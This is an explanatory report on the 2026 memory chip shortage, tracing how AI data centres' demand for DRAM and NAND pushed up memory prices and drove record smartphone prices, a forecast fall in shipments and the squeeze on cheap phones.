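# Record smartphone prices in the 2026 memory shortage

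## What IDC forecast in February 2026

On 26 February 2026 the International Data Corporation (IDC), an American market research firm, forecast the largest fall in smartphone shipments in the industry's history. Makers would ship about 1.1 billion phones in 2026, 12.9% fewer than in 2025 and the lowest number in more than a decade. The average phone would cost 14% more, a record $523. *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) attributed this to a shortage of memory chips. *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (IDC, 2026), a longer commentary from the same day, explained that data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) were outcompeting phone and computer makers for the same chips.

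Francisco Jeronimo, an IDC vice president, described a "tsunami-like shock originating in the memory supply chain" and warned that makers of cheap Android phones would have to pass their costs on to buyers. Nabila Popal, a senior research director who works on IDC's phone data, called the crisis "a structural reset of the entire market", meaning a lasting change in how many phones the industry can sell, which companies sell them and which kinds people buy. Bloomberg's *IDC* (2026), a news story about the forecast, also quotes Popal as saying, "The tariffs and pandemic crisis seem a joke compared to this."

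IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would grow by about 2% in 2027 and 5.2% in 2028. Starting from 1.1 billion phones in 2026, that would bring shipments to roughly 1.18 billion in 2028, recovering only about half of the 2026 decline. This partial recovery helps explain the term "structural reset."

Popal expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 without returning to their old level, and concluded that phones under $100, a segment of 171 million a year, had become "permanently uneconomical". In the commentary, IDC's analysts also called smartphones under $150 economically unsustainable and expected those under $50 to cease to exist. Only the $50 claim is a prediction that a product will disappear, because a maker can keep selling an unprofitable phone for a while, for example to keep its customers from trying another brand.

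### The terms

A phone has two kinds of memory, and the shortage affects both. DRAM, advertised as RAM, is the fast working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash, advertised as storage, keeps photos and apps. As an example of what buyers should expect, IDC said the successor to a phone with 12GB of RAM and 256GB of storage might come with 8GB and 128GB at the same price.

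The bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in one phone, before assembly, marketing, distribution and profit. Memory made up 15–20% of it for a mid-range phone and around 10–15% for an expensive one, according to IDC's December analysis, *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025). For the cheapest phones, a Bloomberg article published nine days before IDC's forecast gives a much higher figure. *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (Mochizuki, 2026) puts DRAM alone at up to 30% of the parts cost "soon", compared with 10% in early 2025.

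Shipments are phones that makers send to shops, carriers and distributors. They can differ from the number people buy, since a distributor can stock up in one quarter and sell those phones in the next. The notes to IDC's count for 2025 say that it includes only new phones, not refurbished ones (IDC, 2026). So if someone buys a used phone instead of a cheap new one, the count doesn't include that purchase.

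The average selling price is the value of all phones shipped divided by their number. It can rise without any phone becoming more expensive if cheap models are no longer sold. Research firms also define the price differently. Counterpoint Research has defined it as the wholesale price that distributors pay makers, and Gartner as the typical "street" price. IDC (2025) defines the term in a paid guide to its phone data, but Popal and Jeronimo did not define it when they announced the $523. That figure is safest to use for comparison with IDC's own earlier averages, rather than as an estimate of what a shopper will pay for a phone.

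### The market in 2025

By IDC's preliminary count, makers shipped 1,260 million phones in 2025, 1.9% more than the year before. Apple shipped 248 million and Samsung 241 million, together 39% of the market. Three Chinese companies followed: Xiaomi with 165 million, Vivo with 104 million and Oppo with 102 million. All other makers combined shipped 400 million, a little under a third of the total.

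Cheap phones were a large part of this. More than 360 million cost less than $150, and 533 million cost less than $200. The second figure comes from GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026), which covers a later IDC forecast. The tiers in the table overlap, so each row includes the phones in the rows above it.

| Price tier | Phones shipped in 2025 | Share of all phones |
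|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 171 million | 14% |
| Under $150 | more than 360 million | about 29% |
| Under $200 | 533 million | 42% |
| All phones | 1,260 million | 100% |

A fall of 12.9% from this level takes away about 163 million phones and leaves 1,098 million. The loss happens to be almost as large as the whole tier under $100, but IDC did not claim that it would consist of those phones. (Reuters printed a slightly different total. Lamba (2026), in *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge*, gave 1.12 billion for 2026, which is what IDC's percentages yield for 2027.)

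### Which makers IDC expected to leave

IDC's Popal said, "We expect consolidation as smaller players exit", but neither Popal nor Jeronimo said which companies would exit, how many, or when.

IDC's analysts also did not define an exit. A phone maker can shut down, sell its brand to a larger rival, withdraw from one country, or stay in business but stop selling phones below a certain price, for example by dropping its $120 model. The analysts meant this last kind when they wrote in the commentary that many vendors would "exit price points entirely". Lamba's paraphrase, in which smaller rivals "struggle or exit the market entirely", made the claim sound firmer.

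In December, IDC's analysts listed TCL, Transsion, Realme, Xiaomi, Lenovo, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Huawei as makers with thin margins. IDC predicted lower margins and higher prices for these companies but did not mention closures. Three of them are among the world's five largest phone makers, so the list is not a reliable guide to which companies IDC meant by "smaller players" in February. Those are more likely to be among the makers of the 400 million phones that IDC groups under "Others".

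A brand's exit may be hard to see in IDC's published figures because IDC counts phones by parent company. If a large maker folds one of its brands into another, its total can stay the same. IDC was more definite about the likely winners, with Popal and Jeronimo naming Apple and Samsung as better placed to get through the crisis and possibly gain market share.

### What the forecast rests on

The 12.9% comes from IDC's Worldwide Quarterly Mobile Phone Tracker, a database of past shipments and forecasts. IDC sells tracker subscriptions to companies that want to check their competitors' revenues, unit sales and average prices. IDC's paid report, *Worldwide Mobile Phone Forecast*, has sections on what drives the market, changes from the previous forecast and methodology, according to its table of contents. People who don't pay get a press release, and IDC describes its method to the public only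 as "proprietary tools and research processes".

IDC's forecast is harder for outsiders to check than its shipment counts. Phone makers that subscribe to IDC know their own shipments and would notice if its counts were badly off. But nobody outside IDC can put a different memory price into its model to see how the forecast fall of 12.9% would change, and the firm published no range of error. These limits don't make the forecast suspect. Bloomberg reported that Counterpoint, which keeps its own count of the market, forecast a fall of 12.4% a day after IDC.

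The forecast had changed quickly, which is the best public clue to how uncertain it was. On 2 December 2025, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025* (Popal, Reith and Scarsella, 2025) predicted that shipments would fall by just 0.9% in 2026, with an average price of $465. (IDC calls this its November forecast.) On 18 December IDC kept that forecast but added two more pessimistic scenarios, with declines of 2.9% and 5.2%. The worse one included a price rise of 6–8%. Ten weeks later, the decline in the official forecast was about two and a half times as large as in that scenario. The 2026 forecast then changed little. IDC put the decline at 13.9% in May, in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (IDC, 2026), and at 14% in December, as reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

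IDC's forecast for the value of the 2026 market hardly changed between November and February. In November it was $578.9 billion. The February figures, 1,098 million phones at an average of $523 each, come to about $574 billion. IDC had cut nearly 150 million phones from its forecast but raised the average price of the rest by almost enough to make up for them. It estimated that revenue would fall by only 0.5% from 2025. Buyers as a group would spend about as much as before and get far fewer phones, which is why IDC's analysts called the revenue picture "deceptively stable".

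IDC published some of its assumptions, mostly in the commentary. One was that makers had rushed to ship phones in late 2025, before more expensive memory reached their factories. Shipments rose 2.3% in the last quarter, to 336 million. IDC then expected a fall of 6.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and a much steeper one from the second quarter on, as smaller makers ran short of memory or the money to buy it.

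Early shipping raises the 2025 total and lowers the 2026 total, so timing accounts for part of the record fall, though apparently a small part. The preliminary count for 2025 was only about 5 million phones above IDC's 2 December forecast, and moving 5 million phones from one year to the next changes the decline by less than a percentage point. The December forecast may already have included some early stocking, which would make the effect somewhat larger.

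Part of the decline that IDC forecast may also come from Apple's release schedule rather than the memory shortage. In the November forecast, Popal and colleagues assumed that Apple would release its next basic iPhone in early 2027 instead of autumn 2026, and that this would cut iPhone shipments by 4.2%, or about 10 million phones. That was nearly all of the 0.9% worldwide decline IDC then expected. Neither of the February publications mentions the delay. If IDC kept it in the model, and there is no obvious reason to drop it, the delay accounts for roughly 10 million of the 163 million-phone decline forecast for 2026.

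IDC named US tariffs as a further risk but did not estimate their effect. In the week before the forecast, the Supreme Court had struck down the Trump administration's broad "reciprocal" tariffs. The administration responded with a 10% tariff on imports under a different legal authority and was working to raise it to 15%. IDC's analysts warned that a 15% tariff would come on top of the higher memory prices, with makers and distributors absorbing some of the cost and consumers paying the rest. They said all these conditions together made precise forecasting "extraordinarily difficult".

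IDC's most important assumption was that memory prices would keep rising in the second half of 2026, but more slowly. Its analysts thought new factories and smaller Chinese suppliers might bring some relief, but too little to change the course of the crisis. In their model, memory prices did not return to 2025 levels "within the forecast horizon". IDC advertises five years of forecasts with its trackers, so that horizon probably ends around 2030, and Popal's "permanently" goes beyond it.

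## How AI data centres raised the price of phone memory

Phone makers compete with data centres for memory because the same factories supply both. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron Technology in the United States make most of the world's DRAM. One factory can produce memory for phones, PCs or servers, though each kind has its own design. A new factory takes years to build and equip, so a company that wants to make much more of one kind within a few quarters has to make less of another.

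AI servers need large amounts of two kinds of DRAM. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips, often eight or twelve layers high, that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data very quickly. Nvidia's Blackwell processor comes with 192GB of HBM. Mochizuki reported that the NVL72, a system with 72 of these processors, has enough memory for a thousand high-end phones. Server DRAM comes on modules that plug into a server's circuit board, and its standard type, DDR5, is also common in PCs.

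Orders for server DRAM surged in late 2025. TrendForce, a Taipei market research firm that tracks memory prices, linked the surge to AI companies using more of their computing power to run models for customers, after earlier using most of it to train new ones. Cloud companies therefore added general-purpose servers to their AI servers, and bought server modules of many sizes instead of mainly the largest. According to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), these orders sharply raised the price of conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM). The DRAM industry's revenue reached $53.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025.

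### Why HBM takes up more of a wafer

An HBM chip is larger than an ordinary DRAM chip of the same capacity because it needs room for tiny vertical wires that carry signals between layers and for a much wider connection to the processor. The hardware news site Wccftech puts the difference in size at 35–45% in *You Can Blame LPDDR5X For Smartphone Price Increases In 2026*.

Stacking wastes some chips because a single bad layer or joint can ruin a whole stack. If each layer goes on correctly 98% of the time, only about 78% of twelve-layer stacks will work (0.98 to the power of 12). Combined with the larger chips, this means each working gigabyte takes roughly 1.8 times as much wafer. The real ratio is higher, in part because larger and more complex chips are more often faulty before stacking. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, then the newest generation, took about three times as much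 wafer as DDR5 for the same amount of memory.

For phone makers, HBM's share of wafers matters more than its share of gigabytes. Mochizuki cites a TrendForce estimate that HBM would take up 23% of DRAM wafer output in 2026, up from 19% in 2025. If HBM uses three times as much wafer per gigabyte as other DRAM, that 23% would yield only about 9% of the world's DRAM gigabytes.

Makers accepted this because HBM earned them more. TrendForce (2025) estimated that HBM3E sold for more than four times the price of DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025. If HBM sells for four times as much per gigabyte and uses three times as much wafer, each wafer earns about a third more, before the cost of stacking. That advantage disappears once DDR5 prices rise by a third, which they did before the end of 2025.

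From then on, memory makers had good reason to put wafers into server DRAM as well. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) describes suppliers moving capacity to both server memory and HBM. TrendForce had expected HBM to become cheaper in 2026, but its price also rose in the second half of the year. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), an electronics trade report, cites TrendForce figures of an 8–13% rise in the third quarter and a forecast 15–20% rise in the fourth. HBM buyers and phone makers now both have to pay enough to keep memory makers from using the wafers for something else.

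### Phone memory inside AI servers

Mobile DRAM is the low-power memory used in phones. Cheap models use the older type, LPDDR4X, and better ones use the newer LPDDR5X. AI servers use LPDDR5X too, because electricity and cooling are expensive in a data centre. It is the main memory for Nvidia's Grace, the general-purpose processor that works alongside the Blackwell chips. Nvidia lists up to 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X for one NVL72 system, enough for about 1,400 phones with 12GB each and more than the system's 13.4 terabytes of HBM.

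Makers of mid-range and expensive phones compete with data centres for factory space and for the same type of memory, LPDDR5X. TrendForce's public summaries list LPDDR5X among the products that cloud companies buy, but don't give the share that ends up in servers, so the size of the direct competition for it is unclear.

### How much of the supply AI buyers take

IDC (2025) called the contest for wafers a "zero-sum game" because each wafer used for HBM leaves one fewer for phones, but it also expected total supply to grow in 2026. It forecast growth of 16% for DRAM and 17% for NAND flash, both below the historical norm. HBM's rise from 19% to 23% of DRAM wafers would have left ordinary DRAM with about 5% fewer wafers if the total had stayed the same, so growth of 16% should have more than made up for it. This suggests that phone makers ran short mainly because servers took most of the growth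 in ordinary DRAM.

Gangwar reported that by December 2026, IDC estimated that long-term supply agreements and committed AI orders together took up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity. Long-term agreements reserve memory for a buyer over several quarters or years. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026), a report on the same forecast, attributes the entire half to AI customers. Gangwar's wording could also include agreements with phone and PC makers, some of which have them. Half is therefore best read as the most that AI customers had reserved, although they could buy more beyond that.

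The four biggest cloud companies would spend roughly $300 billion on memory in 2026, about half the value of all the phones that makers will ship that year. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND will make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' 2026 spending on equipment and buildings, and Mochizuki put the four biggest companies' spending plans at about $650 billion, though TrendForce may count a somewhat different group. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) put the value of the year's phone shipments at $613 billion.

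The 47% is partly a result of the price rise, so using it to prove what caused the rise would be circular. If cloud companies paid three times the old price on average, the same chips at the old price would have made up only about 23% of a smaller total. TrendForce named higher contract prices as one reason for the growth in spending.

Data centres have also driven up the price of NAND flash, the memory used for storage, even though it is made on separate production lines from DRAM. TrendForce expected data centres' demand for solid-state drives, measured in capacity, to grow by more than 80% in 2026, and most of the additional supply already had a buyer. IDC's figures show the average NAND price rising by 63% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 47% for DRAM. Evertiq reported that by the fourth quarter phone makers were mostly using up their stock of storage chips and buying just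 enough to stay on good terms with suppliers.

### The older memory in cheap phones

Separately, LPDDR4X became scarce because the Korean and American suppliers planned to cut production sharply or end it in 2025 and 2026, as they normally do when a newer generation replaces an older one. But many phones still used LPDDR4X, which made up about 42% of all mobile DRAM by capacity in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Tightening of LPDDR4X Supply Drives Up Prices*.

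A phone maker can't always switch to the newer type, because the processor has to support it. Many processors for entry-level phones work only with LPDDR4X, including a wide range of the 4G chips in the cheapest models. Others support both, but phone makers had stayed with LPDDR4X because it was cheap. Chinese memory makers, often with government subsidies, had plenty of capacity to make it. When the larger suppliers announced their withdrawal, phone makers rushed to buy what was left.

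LPDDR4X prices rose faster than LPDDR5X prices in the third quarter of 2025 (TrendForce, *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q25*, 2025), before the steepest increases in server memory prices. TrendForce expected LPDDR4X output to shrink by at least 10% in 2026, a reduction equal to about 4% of all mobile DRAM. For phones that can use only LPDDR4X, however, the relevant shortage is the full 10%.

TrendForce expected LPDDR5X to become more plentiful in 2026 and cheaper than LPDDR4X, which would give phone makers a reason to switch. But LPDDR5X was also in demand for AI servers, and in the second quarter of 2026 its price rose by even more than that of LPDDR4X. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 2Q26* (2026) forecast that mid-range and cheap phones would keep relying on LPDDR4X for the time being. This left the makers of cheap phones dependent on memory that the big suppliers were abandoning.

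### Prices quarter by quarter

Large buyers negotiate a contract price with memory makers, usually each quarter. In the fourth quarter of 2025, contract prices rose sharply for all mobile DRAM. Some makers temporarily stopped quoting prices, and the increases for phone memory then became considerably larger, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 4Q25* (2025). TrendForce's public summary gives no percentage, but the company forecast a 45–50% rise for conventional DRAM as a whole, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025).

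TrendForce reported an even larger increase in the first quarter of 2026. American phone companies settled their contracts first, while Chinese companies were due to settle after the Lunar New Year. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 1Q26* (2026) says that every kind of buyer had to accept higher prices to get any supply, and that memory makers gave priority to their most profitable products. In IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), Nabila Popal later said that memory costs had risen by roughly 50–100% each quarter before the third quarter.

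TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* gives separate second-quarter figures for the two types of mobile DRAM. Samsung raised its prices sharply in one step, while SK Hynix planned to raise them more gradually.

| Quarter | Mobile DRAM, change from previous quarter | Broader DRAM figure |
|---|---|---|
| 4Q25 | sharp rise, no percentage | 45–50% (conventional DRAM, SemiMedia) |
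| 1Q26 | larger than in 4Q25 (TrendForce) | roughly 50–100% (all memory, IDC) |
| 2Q26 | LPDDR4X at least 70–75%, LPDDR5X 78–83% (TrendForce) | 47% (average DRAM, TechSpot) |
| 3Q26 | 8–13% (TrendForce) | 13–18% (conventional DRAM, Evertiq) |
| 4Q26 (forecast) | smaller than in 3Q26 | 10–15% (conventional DRAM, Evertiq) |

By the third quarter phone makers had 12–14 weeks of mobile DRAM in stock and no longer accepted whatever price a supplier named. Samsung, already the most expensive supplier, raised its prices by only around 5%. TrendForce expected SK Hynix and the Chinese maker CXMT to raise theirs by more, to catch up. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reported that TrendForce expected mobile DRAM prices to keep rising in the fourth quarter, though more slowly than in the third. Falling phone production was reducing demand, but memory makers were still moving capacity to servers,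 so phone makers' allocations remained tight. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported that on 18 November TrendForce repeated its forecast of a 10–15% price rise for general-purpose DRAM and expected smaller increases in 2027.

Because these increases compound, a 50% rise in the first quarter, the low end of IDC's range, would mean that LPDDR4X cost 2.8 to 3 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as at the end of 2025, and LPDDR5X 2.9 to 3.1 times as much. If prices rose another 5% in the fourth quarter, both would cost around three times as much as a year earlier.

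Popal gave a higher figure in October, when she said that memory costs had risen by about 350% "since last year", to 4.5 times the old price. The starting point probably explains most of the difference. If "last year" means the third quarter of 2025, her figure also includes the jump at the end of that year, which TrendForce put at 45–50% for conventional DRAM. Including that jump brings the total to 4 to 4.7 times the starting price.

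Counterpoint Research's figures show a similar increase. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher, as reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high. This average includes HBM and server DRAM, so a shift towards more expensive products could account for some of the increase. Still, data from three firms roughly agree, so a fourfold rise over the year to the third quarter of 2026 is well supported.

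### How a small shortage can multiply the price

In February 2026 GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, put the gap between supply and demand at 4% for DRAM and 3% for NAND, according to Mochizuki. Whether a shortage as small as 4% could quadruple the price depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 1% price rise reduces purchases by about 0.1%.

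If the elasticity is constant and supply is fixed, the price has to rise until buyers give up the missing amount:

new price ÷ old price = (1 − gap)^(−1 ÷ elasticity)

With a gap of 4% and an elasticity of 0.1, the price rises by about 50%. For the price to quadruple, the elasticity would have to be near 0.03, meaning that doubling the price would reduce purchases by only about 2%.

Phone makers seem to respond more than that. IDC expected them to ship 14% fewer phones in 2026, while TrendForce projected 10% more DRAM in the average phone. Together, these forecasts imply that the phone industry would use about 5% less DRAM while DRAM prices roughly tripled, an elasticity of 0.05. But demand would probably have grown without the shortage. If it would have grown by 10%, the elasticity is about 0.14. The calculation is crude because it combines two firms' forecasts and assumes the price was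 high all year, but it makes 0.1 more believable for phones than 0.03.

Cloud companies are less likely to cut back when memory prices rise, because memory is one part of a much larger project and a data centre full of expensive AI processors is of little use without it. They have also reserved much of what they need. If buyers who account for half of demand won't cut back at any likely price, the rest have to absorb the whole shortage. A 4% gap then means an 8% cut for phones, PCs, cars and everything else, and the price has to rise much further to force that cut.

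| Gap between demand and supply | Who cuts back | Elasticity of those buyers | Price compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | everyone | 0.1 | 1.5 times |
| 4% | everyone | 0.03 | 3.9 times |
| 4% | half the market | 0.1 | 2.3 times |
| 6.5% | half the market | 0.1 | 4 times |
| 13% | everyone | 0.1 | 4 times |

A shortage of about 6.5% would be enough to quadruple the price if AI buyers kept their half. Mochizuki noted that the true shortage was probably larger than 4%, because GF Securities had not yet allowed for low stocks in some industries. The estimate also dates from after the first large price increases, so it only has to account for the later ones. A small measured shortage is compatible with the price rise as long as one large group of buyers barely cuts its purchases when prices go up.

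By the same formula, if the LPDDR4X phase-out cut supply by 10% and elasticity was 0.1, the price would almost triple even without demand from AI. The actual effect must have been smaller, because some phone makers could switch to LPDDR5X or buy from Chinese suppliers.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

Some conditions for the shortage were in place before AI companies placed their largest orders. Demand for phones and PCs slumped in 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic, so memory makers cut production and held back on new capacity. The industry has repeatedly built too many factories when prices were high and too few when they were low. In November 2025 TrendForce described suppliers' stocks as back at healthy levels, which suggests they had sold off the surplus from the slump and had little left to meet a surge in orders.

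Buyers then worsened the shortage by ordering early. Each extra week of stock adds almost 2% to a company's purchases for the year, so going from nine weeks of stock to thirteen would add nearly 8%, twice the shortage that GF Securities had estimated. Mochizuki quotes a PC maker who said Micron's decision to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, set off a "stampede". Counterpoint saw panic buying among car makers. As late as October 2026, IDC reported that some phone makers had raised their production plans despite weak sales, because they expected parts to become harder to get in 2027.

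Long-term agreements can have a similar effect. TrendForce found that phone makers with comfortable stocks were still trying to buy the full volumes in their contracts to get priority the following year. According to TechSpot, some AI data centre operators also secured chips early, before they had the electricity to run them.

The suppliers also had unusual power over prices. With three companies making most of the product, a phone maker that refuses one quote has few alternatives, and in the first half of 2026 phone makers accepted quotes "almost unconditionally", according to TrendForce. Samsung also shortened its contracts, reviewing them about every quarter instead of the usual once a year, a manager at a laptop maker told Bloomberg. This let Samsung raise prices sooner. None of this shows that the three companies acted together, because when all of them are sold out, each can raise its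 prices without losing customers to the others.

AI demand gave memory makers their power over prices, and the third quarter of 2026 is the best test of how much it mattered. Phone shipments fell by 22% from a year earlier, and phone makers had about three months of mobile DRAM in stock. In an ordinary memory cycle, the price would probably have fallen, but it rose by another 8–13% as SK Hynix and CXMT tried to catch up with Samsung's higher prices. TrendForce expected the shift of capacity to servers and HBM to keep prices from falling back in the fourth quarter. The same shift probably supported prices in the third quarter too, since memory makers could use their wafers for other buyers instead of cutting prices for phone makers. Purchases under long-term agreements may also have supported prices a little, but most of those agreements would have little value without the expectation that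 AI buyers would keep supplies tight.

Assigning AI a fixed percentage of the price increase would be misleading, because the causes amplified one another. AI orders came when the industry had little spare capacity and low stocks, and fear of a shortage led other buyers to order more. Without the AI orders, phone makers would probably still have faced a sharp rise in LPDDR4X prices in 2025, but it seems unlikely that prices for all mobile DRAM would have kept rising through the third quarter of 2026 while phone sales collapsed.

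In May 2026 IDC named the US-Iran war as a new source of costs for phone makers, on top of the cost of memory, because it had raised oil and transport prices. IDC still called the memory shortage the "dominant force" behind the fall in shipments, and it did not estimate the war's effect separately.

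## What dearer memory does to the cost of building a phone

In mid-February 2026, Bloomberg estimated that DRAM could soon make up as much as 30% of a cheap phone's parts cost, up from 10%. The estimate leaves out storage, which costs almost as much as DRAM in many phones. Bloomberg gives no source for the two percentages, but cites Counterpoint Research for the view that the effect would be greatest on cheap phones, whose makers have little power to raise prices.

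For DRAM's share to triple, its price has to more than triple, because dearer DRAM also raises the total cost of the parts. If DRAM starts at a share s of that total and its price is multiplied by m, while the other parts cost the same as before, then:

new share = sm ÷ (1 − s + sm)

Suppose a phone has $100 of parts, including $10 of DRAM. If DRAM rises to 30% of the total while the other parts still cost $90, that $90 must be 70% of the new total. The total is therefore about $129, and the DRAM costs about $39, or 3.9 times its old price. The phone then costs 29% more to build.

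The total rises by s × (m − 1), so the same increase in memory prices raises the cost of a phone far more if memory was already a large part of that cost. The table applies the formula to DRAM and NAND flash together, with both at four times their old price.

| Memory's starting share | Rise in total parts cost | Memory's new share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 31% |
| 15% | 45% | 41% |
| 20% | 60% | 50% |
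| 30% | 90% | 63% |

### Cheap, mid-priced and flagship phones

Counterpoint Research runs a service that takes phones apart and estimates what each part costs. Its *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (March 2026) gives cost estimates for three typical phones, sorted by wholesale price. The cheapest has eMMC storage, an older and slower kind of NAND flash than the UFS storage in the other two.

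| Wholesale price | Memory fitted | Share of parts cost, 1Q26 | Share expected in 2Q26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 6GB LPDDR4X, 128GB eMMC | 43% for both | not given |
| $400–600 | 8GB LPDDR5X, 256GB UFS 4.0 | DRAM 14%, NAND 11% | DRAM 20%, NAND 16% |
| Over $800 | 16GB LPDDR5X, 512GB UFS 4.1 | not given | DRAM 23%, NAND 18% |

If parts other than memory stayed at the same price, the cheap phone's total parts cost rose by 25% in a single quarter. The formula then implies that memory already made up about 29% of the total at the end of 2025. For every $100 of parts at that time, the cost of memory rose from $29 to $54, or 87%, in three months. That is near the top of the range in Counterpoint's price tracker, which recorded increases of over 50% for DRAM and over 90% for NAND that quarter.

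These figures also provide a check on the Bloomberg estimate. In the two more expensive phones, storage costs about four-fifths as much as DRAM. If that ratio also holds for the cheap phone, DRAM made up about 24% of its parts cost in the first quarter. Phone memory prices then rose by more than 80% in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026), which would lift DRAM's share to about 32% and that of DRAM and storage together to 58%. So DRAM probably passed 30% of a cheap phone's parts cost within a few months of Mochizuki's article.

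By July Counterpoint estimated that parts for a low-end phone had cost 70% more in the second quarter than a year earlier, with memory responsible for almost all of the increase. Parts cost 52% more for a mid-priced phone and nearly 50% more for a premium one. Wccftech reported that the firm's estimates in late 2025 had been 25% for low-end phones, 15% for mid-priced phones and 10% for premium phones. Low-end phones still had the largest increase, but it was now about one and a half times the premium increase, down from two and a half times. One likely reason is that the price of LPDDR5X, the type of memory in better phones, rose faster than that of LPDDR4X in the second quarter.

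Counterpoint's March and July estimates for cheap phones don't quite agree. A 25% rise in the cost of parts in the first quarter, followed by an 80% rise in memory prices in the second, would have made the parts about 68% more expensive in six months. That accounts for almost all of the 70% rise in the July estimate, which also covers the second half of 2025, when LPDDR4X prices were already rising. The July estimate may assume a phone with less memory, or a smaller price rise for older types of memory.

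### Why the flagship costs more dollars and the cheap phone suffers more

The flagship in Counterpoint's March estimates has 2.7 times as much DRAM and four times as much storage as the cheap phone, both of faster types. Counterpoint expected its parts cost to rise by $100–150 by the second quarter. That range now looks low. If $150 were an increase of nearly 50%, the parts would have cost only a little over $300 a year earlier, which isn't much for a phone that sells for more than $800 wholesale. Counterpoint later estimated an increase of nearly $300 for Apple's 1TB iPhone 18 Pro Max over the equivalent iPhone 17 Pro Max.

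Compared with the price of the phone, though, the cheap model's increase is much larger. Omdia, another market research firm, expected the memory in a phone under $100 to cost $70 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $14 a year earlier, according to ChannelNews' *AI Memory Crunch Smashing Cheap Smartphone Sales*. The extra $56 is more than half of what the phone sells for. Even a $150 increase on a flagship is less than a fifth of its wholesale price. (TechNews' *AI 帶動記憶體成本狂飆，百美元平價手機恐面臨絕版危機* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same estimate, gives $14 and $70 as the cost of all the parts. ChannelNews is more likely to be right, since $14 would hardly buy the parts for a whole smartphone.)

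If the other parts of such a phone cost $25, a rise in the cost of memory from $14 to $70 takes the total for parts from $39 to $95. A maker selling the phone for $99 then has $4 left to cover assembly, transport, tax, the retailer's margin and its own. The $25 is a guess, but it fits Omdia's estimate that memory made up just over 64% of the parts cost of these phones in the first quarter. At that share, memory would have cost about $44, which is between the $14 and the $70. Jusy Hong, a senior research manager at Omdia, said it had become "impossible" to make a phone selling for less than $100 at a profit.

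A $150 phone has only a little more room to absorb higher costs. If its parts cost $100 and the maker keeps $8 of profit, a 25% rise in parts cost adds $25, about three times that profit. A flagship with a $200 profit could absorb a $150 rise and still make $50. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what IDC (2026) meant when it wrote in its February commentary that the "math simply does not work" for a $150 phone.

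Makers of expensive phones can also save on other parts, and Omdia gives examples in *Global smartphones priced below $400 will decline by 22%*. Some Chinese makers have gone back to an older type of OLED screen in certain high-end models, which saves $3–5 per phone. Using a previous-generation main processor can cut the cost of that chip by 30–40%. Makers can also use fewer cameras or smaller image sensors. The screen saving is tiny next to $100–150. The processor saving matters more because the processor was the most expensive part of a premium phone until DRAM overtook it in the second quarter.

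A cheap phone already has a basic screen, camera and processor, so there is little left to downgrade. Fitting less memory helps, but a smaller chip still has to be tested and packaged. Tom's Hardware's *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* calls this a "cost floor". Going from 6GB to 4GB therefore removes a third of the memory but saves less than a third of the DRAM cost.

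Switching from the scarce LPDDR4X to LPDDR5X is not simple either. Manufacturers mostly pair LPDDR4X with eMMC or early UFS storage, and according to Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone OEMs Migrating to Older Budget SoCs*, moving to LPDDR5X also pushes phones towards newer storage. A manufacturer that switches may pay more for both memory and storage, on top of the cost of a processor that supports them.

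### The iPhone 18 Pro

Apple's phones are a good test of the share formula because TrendForce published both memory's share and the change in total cost. TrendForce's *iPhone 18 Pro BOM Cost Expected to Surge Nearly 40%* (2026) compares the 256GB iPhone 18 Pro with the previous year's model. Memory rose from around 10% of the parts cost to about 34%. If the other parts' cost had stayed the same, memory would cost 4.6 times as much as before and the total would be 36% higher. TrendForce estimated that the total rose 38%, so memory accounts for nearly all of the increase.

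The iPhone 18 Pro also has a more advanced processor, which probably costs more, but Apple tried to negotiate lower prices for other components. TrendForce's figures imply that these two effects roughly cancelled out. For every $100 of parts in the older phone, the parts other than memory went from $90 to about $91, though "around 10%" is a rounded figure, so the change could be a few dollars higher or lower.

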